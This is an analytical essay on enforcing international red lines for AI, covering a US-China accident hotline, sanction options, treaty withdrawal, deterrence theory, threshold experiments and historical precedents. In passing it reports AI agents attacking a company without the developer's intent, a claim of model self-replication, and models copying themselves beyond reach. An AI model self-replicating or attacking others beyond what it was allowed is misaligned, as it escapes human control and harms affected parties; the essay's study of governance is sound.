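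The United States and China have jointly endorsed one red line. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither military had much reason to give AI that control, and the two presidents did not arrange inspections or name anyone to rule on a breach.

The latest agreement between the United States and China, reached by Presidents Trump and Xi at a summit on 24 September 2026, provides for a hotline for AI accidents. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, Lee, a law professor in Seoul, considers the hotline the noteworthy result of a largely ceremonial meeting. Lee thinks comprehensive regulation could take years, and that emergency measures may be the most the two sides can agree on for now.

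A hotline could be very valuable if an American model attacked a Chinese company by accident, because the US government could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement in 1971, promising to notify each other immediately of nuclear accidents that might risk war. But a hotline would not commit the United States or China to accept anyone else's judgement of what had happened. The two countries had also promised another exchange by November, according to Axios, but the hotline was still not operating in the middle of that month.

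The table compares the proposals with the bodies that already exist.

| Body | Members | Who finds the facts | Who rules, and by what vote | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Any state; only the United States and China on the Council at first | Technical body, inspectors and national intelligence | The Council, if both members agree | Five days for an explanation; no deadline for a ruling | None |
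| Institution in the September call | UN members | Unspecified, though it would "enable verification" | Nobody; states meet and discuss | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Market coalition in PYMNTS | Middle powers | Independent auditors and shared test facilities | Unspecified; probably each country's regulator | Before release | Unspecified; probably national courts |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | The institutes, where developers give access | Nobody | No deadlines | None needed |
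| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The experts, from existing research | Nobody | One report a year | None needed |
| US-China hotline | Two governments | Each government, about its own side | Nobody | Immediate, once it operates | None needed |

### The goal for the end of 2026

Governments have not reached the agreement that the Global Call's signatories asked for. No treaty or other international text sets operational red lines for AI with robust enforcement. At the end of October, LaForge and Orr were still urging middle powers to establish red lines and looking ahead to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

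The organisers' version of the goal, a start to negotiations, also appears unmet. The September call comes closest, because leaders signed it themselves and asked for a new institution. But they named no red line and asked UN members only to "explore" the idea. A General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement in the last days of December could still satisfy the organisers' version, but it would come too late for the version that more than 300 people signed.

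## What would follow a ruling, and whether a line can hold without one

If governments agree on red lines in 2027 or later, they will still have to decide what happens after someone rules that a developer or a country has crossed one. The possible responses range from a demand for documents to military force. Nearly all of them would also harm the party that orders them, which gives that party a reason to hesitate.

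| Response | Who could order it | Cost to whoever orders it | Could it reverse the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of records and incidents | The European Commission, for models on the EU market; American states, under their reporting laws | Little, though published details could help attackers | No, but other organisations can protect themselves |
| Suspended release | The developer; the Commission; Chinese regulators, before a launch | Its own customers or citizens lose a useful product | It stops further use of a closed model, but not of downloaded copies |
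| Halted training | The developer; the technical body in MIRI's draft treaty, if states adopted it | A company or country that stops alone falls behind | It prevents harm from the unfinished model, but not from existing ones |
| Lost market access | The Commission, for a single model; a coalition of middle powers, if they formed one | Worse or dearer products, and possible retaliation | No |
| Sanctions on a company or state | National governments; the Security Council, unless a permanent member vetoes them | Lost trade and possible retaliation | No |
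| Withdrawal from the agreement | Any party, under most treaties | It gives up inspections and frees the offender from the rules | No, and it may add to the harm |
| Force | Any government with the means, but lawfully only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval | Deaths and the risk of a wider war | It can destroy chips, but not copies of a model stored elsewhere |

Almost none of the responses in the table can undo a serious breach. If a model has copied itself onto computers that nobody can identify, neither fining the developer nor bombing its data centre would stop the copies. The harsher responses mainly discourage the next developer. Disclosure is milder, but it can limit harm already under way, because other organisations can change their passwords and look for intruders once they know about an attack.

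A government that punished a foreign developer by cutting off its chips would face pressure from its own exporters, whose costs can be large. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge when the US government restricted sales of its H20 chip to China in April 2025, although that restriction was not a penalty for a breach. In August the government agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip again in return for 15% of the revenue.

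### Automatic and discretionary responses

Governments could set an automatic response to every ruling or let officials choose one each time. An automatic response deters better because a developer can't hope to persuade officials to waive the punishment. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by crossing a line and lose $300 million if punished, and inspectors have a 60% chance of catching it. If punishment always follows, the expected loss is 0.6 × $300 million, or $180 million, which is more than the gain. If officials punish only 40% of the developers caught, the expected loss falls to $72 million, so crossing the line becomes profitable on average.

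An automatic response also penalizes developers for the inspectors' mistakes. If inspectors wrongly flag 5% of compliant developers, each compliant developer can expect to lose $15 million. Crossing the line then adds $165 million to the expected penalty, which is still enough to deter. But if they wrongly flag 30%, crossing adds only $90 million, which is less than the developer would gain, so the penalty no longer deters a breach. In the earlier example of a test for breaches, 49 of the 67 flagged systems were compliant, and an automatic halt would have stopped all 49.

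The United States has tried automatic penalties for nuclear tests. A 1994 law required sanctions on any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that exploded a nuclear device. India tested in May 1998 anyway, and Pakistan followed later that month. President Clinton imposed the sanctions, but American farmers stood to lose wheat sales to Pakistan, and by July Congress had exempted farm exports. Legislators can change an automatic rule when it starts to hurt their own voters, and an AI company that expects this will take the threat less seriously.

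Discretion suits cases where the evidence is doubtful or the breach is minor, but it invites bargaining. The European Union limits government deficits to 3% of GDP, yet national finance ministers decide on the penalties. In November 2003 they suspended the procedure against France and Germany. In 2016 they found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to correct their deficits, and then cancelled both fines. The EU has never fined a country for running an excessive deficit. The limit was clear and the ministers did make rulings, but they represented governments that might one day need leniency themselves.

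A reasonable compromise would be to make minor, reversible responses automatic and leave the others to judgement. A failed test could trigger immediate disclosure and a two-week pause in release without anyone's approval. Sanctions would need a separate decision. The pause could also continue until a majority voted to lift it, so that delay would not help the accused.

### How parties leave an agreement

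International law allows a country to leave an agreement after another party commits a serious enough breach. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty prohibited. Russia denied the charge throughout, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. This ended the dispute, but it also meant that neither country had to respect the limit any longer.

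A state accused of a breach can also leave the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, citing hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution, and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal. This lets them argue that North Korea is in breach, but it has not brought the inspectors back.

An AI agreement would also need a way to end once it had achieved its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed eight arms-control and environmental regimes and found that none defines when the whole treaty has achieved its purpose and lapses. They mostly regulate early withdrawal by individual countries. That gap matters more for AI, because a limit on training that outlasted the danger would place a heavy burden on the parties.

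Finke assumes a cap on computing power similar to MIRI's, with the NATO countries and China as members, and recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

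The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre to house the chips. No frontier data centre has so far been built in less than about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. Without such an outsider, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

Each possible condition for ending the cap gives somebody a chance to cheat. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies that expect the agreement to lapse can stockpile chips and start training the next day. If the cap ended after a period without AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause one. Finke rates progress in safety research and preparation as the most accurate condition, but calls how to measure it an open problem. In one study of resistance to misuse that Finke cites, paid testers worked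 about 3,000 hours in total, and none got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days.

A treaty that expires after five years, or that members can leave in four months, is weaker than a permanent red line. Finke thinks limits on dangerous abilities, such as self-replication, might not need an expiry date, because they would describe the danger itself rather than use computing power as a stand-in for it. But nobody has yet defined these abilities in a way developers could not get around.

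### Why a developer might not believe the threat

Because great powers have no technical means of halting each other's training, Finke expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations. The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how countries make costly threats believable, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. The American garrison in West Berlin, for example, was far too small to stop a Soviet army, but an attack would have killed American soldiers, making it very hard for a president to stay out of the war.

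AI agreements could use a technical version of this commitment. Finke mentions proposals in which the parties jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop training by withholding its key. If the keys also expired every month unless all parties renewed them, training could stop without anyone having to decide to stop it. But any party could also stop everyone's work for unrelated reasons, which may be why no government has accepted the arrangement.

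Schelling also explained, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), how small steps can wear down a commitment. His example is a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no step is different enough from the last to justify a punishment. AI development could easily follow this pattern. A model that writes 80% of its successor's code is not very different from one that writes 70%, and a company can describe each increase as ordinary progress.

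He thought the most durable limits involve a difference in kind. "No gas" is a simple rule that enemies can follow without negotiating, while "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. Most of the Beijing lines are closer to "some gas" because they prohibit only undue power-seeking or substantial help with weapons.

Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, advised in *Drawing Red Lines Right* (2014) against being vague about both the line and the consequences. NATO's founding treaty is clear that an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but it lets each ally choose what action to take. The AI declarations leave both the line and the consequences open, so a developer can doubt that it has crossed a line and that anything would follow if it had.

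Tertrais has also written about red lines that governments declared and then failed to enforce. In *The Thick Red Line*, Lewis and Tertrais (2017) argue that the United States badly mishandled its response to the 2013 chemical attack in Syria and needlessly harmed its relations with France. An AI coalition would risk similar harm to its members' relations if one member prepared to shut out a developer and a larger one then backed out. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, later declared his own two red lines in Syria, on chemical weapons and humanitarian access. In March 2018, a commentary by the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, observed that the access had not materialised in Ghouta. France joined air strikes over chemical weapons the next month, but lack of access is ongoing, so there is no obvious moment to respond.

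Drawing a line also puts pressure on whoever drew it. Sir Peter Westmacott, a former British ambassador to Washington whom Erdem quotes, dislikes red lines because a government has to act once someone crosses them "whether or not the circumstances have changed". For AI, the circumstances will often have changed. A regulator might threaten to withdraw a model when few people use it, and have to decide whether to carry out the threat after hospitals and banks have come to depend on the model.

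The timing also affects what kind of threat the regulator makes. *Crossing the Red Line*, an article on the legal limits of such threats, distinguishes deterrent threats, which protect the status quo, from compellent ones, which try to change it. A warning not to release a model is deterrent, while an order to withdraw one is compellent. Schelling considered compellent threats harder, because the other side has to give something up in public. This is another reason to make the decision before release.

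### Experiments with a dangerous threshold

Fear of the danger itself could partly replace a penalty. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the benefit of avoiding a known threshold is high enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement". Countries then have no reason to cheat, because they would bring the catastrophe on themselves. If this also held for AI, countries might respect a red line even if nobody could rule on a breach.

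In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the idea on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four treatments. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost a further sum, normally €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding. Nobody told them the game was about climate change.

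In the simplest treatment, the players knew that the group needed 150 chips, or 15 each. Each player's 15 chips cost €6. If the other nine bought theirs, a player who bought none saved €6 but lost €0.75 in shared benefits and another €15 because the group fell short. Nobody could gain by cheating, as long as they trusted the others to pay. Economists call this a coordination game.

In another treatment, the players knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each additional chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to the buyer, on top of the usual €0.05, so each euro spent on an expensive chip returned €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group as a whole. The players therefore faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would have been better off if all had paid, but each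 player did better by leaving it to the others.

The same arithmetic predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the range is *w* chips wide, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only when

15/*w* + 0.05 ≥ 1, which is the same as *w* ≤ 15.8.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction by comparing five ranges, with 100 students for each. The table combines the two studies with later experiments by other researchers.

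| Experiment | Threshold | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Dannenberg, groups of ten | Known: 150 chips | 8 of 10 |
| | Known, but the loss could be €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 |
| | Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 |
| | Between 100 and 200, with the loss also uncertain | 0 of 10 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg, same game | Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 |
| | Between 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 |
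| | Between 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, groups of six | Known: $120 | 9 of 10 |
| | Between $0 and $240 | 3 of 10 |
| | Narrowed halfway through to $84–156 | 4 of 10 |
| | Narrowed halfway through to $108–132 | 7 of 10 |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, groups of five | Known: 100 tokens | 25 of 25 |
| | Between 50 and 150 | 20 of 25 |
| | Known: 150 tokens | 16 of 25 |
| | Between 100 and 200 | 7 of 25 |

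In the first two studies, success means that the group was certain to avoid the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce success, but uncertainty about the threshold reduced it sharply. In the 2012 study, players facing an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than players who knew it, about 166 chips on average compared with 150, but then bought only about half as many chips. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% of players gave less than they had pledged. The change in results between a threshold range of ten chips and one of 20 fits the prediction well. The 2014 results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012 exactly, so the two studies probably share those groups, which would make the evidence somewhat less independent than it appears.

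In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play over ten rounds, so players could see whether others kept their word. Success here means reaching the middle of the range. A precise warning halfway through seemed to help many groups succeed, but with only ten groups per treatment, the improvement could have been chance. The same researchers report a larger experiment, with 750 people, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. Most groups coped with uncertainty when the target took half of their money, but when it took three-quarters, more than a third failed even though they knew exactly where the threshold was. Among other groups, which learned halfway through that the threshold was higher than they had thought, only 28% to 36% reached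 the new target, even after a precise warning.

### What the experiments suggest for AI lines

A vague red line for AI puts developers in a similar position to the players who faced an uncertain threshold. If nobody knows how much self-improvement is too much, one cautious company reduces the danger only slightly and bears the whole burden of its caution. The experiments suggest that companies and governments would then announce strict goals, promise less than the goals require, and do less than they promised. They also suggest that people can cooperate even if they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. But every player in the experiments faced a definite loss, while some governments and developers think the risk from AI is close to zero.

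A more precise text might not solve the problem. The players feared the known threshold because crossing it cost them €15. An AI treaty could set a limit of exactly 10^24 operations, but nothing terrible would happen at 10^24 plus one, and everybody would know that. Drafters can specify where the legal line is, but they can't remove the uncertainty about where the danger begins. The treaty would therefore have to impose a loss on anyone who crosses the line. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar lesson for climate policy and recommend the kind of trade restrictions that the Montreal Protocol used against countries outside the treaty. For AI, the closest equivalent is losing access to markets or chips.

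The analogy is limited in several ways. The players' contributions added up, so one player could make up for another who gave little. With a dangerous AI capability, one developer may be enough to cause the harm, whatever the others do. If each of five developers has an independent 95% chance of respecting a line, the chance that all five will is about 77%. The players were also equally rich and saw each other's contributions at the end, while frontier developers differ greatly in wealth and can hide what they train. The stakes were also small. In the first experiment, a student who contributed nothing still went home with at least €11 when the group failed.

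### Lines that have held without a judge

The best argument that a red line can hold without a judge is that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although no court has ever had the power to punish a country for doing so. The International Court of Justice came closest to ruling on the question in a 1996 advisory opinion, but it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake. Fear of retaliation explains only part of this restraint. The United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, nor did Britain against Argentina, though neither opponent had any.

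The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of the non-use of nuclear weapons to a taboo, a shared belief that using them is unthinkable. The belief took time to develop. In 1955 President Eisenhower said in public that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons as one would use a bullet. Schelling thought that each year of non-use strengthened the convention. The taboo may still be weaker than it looks. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2017 that a majority of Americans in a survey experiment would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

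Everyone would also know at once if a country crossed the nuclear line, and a judge is less necessary when nobody disputes the facts. Most AI lines lack this advantage. The understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear launches is just as simple to state, but outsiders could not easily tell whether a country was keeping to it.

Human cloning is another possible precedent. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, for a declaration asking states to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity. The declaration is not binding and created no body to enforce it. Scientists have not confirmed the birth of any cloned child, although in January 2018 a laboratory in Shanghai announced the birth of two cloned monkeys.

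It is doubtful how much of this the declaration achieved. Britain had already made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, and other countries had similar laws, so many scientists who tried it could be taken to court. Cloning also fails often and few parents want it, so hardly anyone had reason to try. Where governments disagreed, the declaration seems to have changed little. Britain voted against it and went on allowing scientists to clone embryos for research, and in 2013 a team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos.

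AI companies have adopted something like red lines in the Seoul commitments and in their safety frameworks. OpenAI delayed Astra and held back its successor without an order from any regulator, which is decent evidence that a public promise can influence a company. But Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when competition made it hard to keep, and OpenAI turned a promised halt into a partial one. A company can follow such a norm for years and still drop it when it matters most.

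### When nothing follows a crossing

People who want enforcement argue that declaring a line and then not responding when someone crosses it is worse than declaring none, because everyone learns that they can cross it without consequences. In *When Redlines Fail*, Altman and Powers (2022) point out that an adversary can ignore a line and leave whoever drew it to decide what to do, but they don't recommend giving up red lines altogether.

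Researchers disagree about whether backing down once makes later threats less credible. Daryl Press studied how leaders judged their opponents in several crises, including those over Berlin and Cuba, and concluded in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that they looked at the opponent's power and interests, not at whether it had kept its word before. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015) used statistics on a large number of disputes and found that a country's past behaviour was closely connected to whether others challenged it later. Both could be right, since leaders in the middle of a crisis may look mainly at the balance of forces, while a reputation for weakness makes crises more likely.

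For AI, it probably matters more what developers learn from how other developers are treated. So far, they have seen little to fear. No authority ruled on the Fudan researchers' claim about self-replication, and the signatories of the Beijing statement did not invoke their own lines after the Hugging Face attack. Saying that this silence caused any later breach would go too far, because OpenAI's agents were not weighing the penalties and the company did not intend the attack. The silence more likely weakens the lines themselves, since a company deciding how much to spend on containment has no precedent to worry about.

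Gene editing offers a more encouraging example of what one response can do. In December 2015 an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until the safety questions had been settled and society broadly agreed. The statement had no legal force, and in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it anyway. Scientists around the world condemned him. A year later an ordinary national court in Shenzhen, which needed no international treaty to act, sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Hardly anyone has openly tried to repeat the experiment, though someone may have done so in secret.

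Some AI red lines could hold without a ruling. A ban on AI-generated child abuse material has wide support, few respectable companies want to break it, and national courts already deal with such cases. A ban on self-replication is much less likely to hold, because copying software is routine, a breach could go unnoticed, and the skills an agent needs to replicate itself also make it commercially useful. A ban on self-improvement is less likely still, because the leading developers regard self-improvement as their main route to better models and each step looks much like the last. A company that stopped voluntarily would give up its most valuable research without knowing whether its rivals had stopped too.
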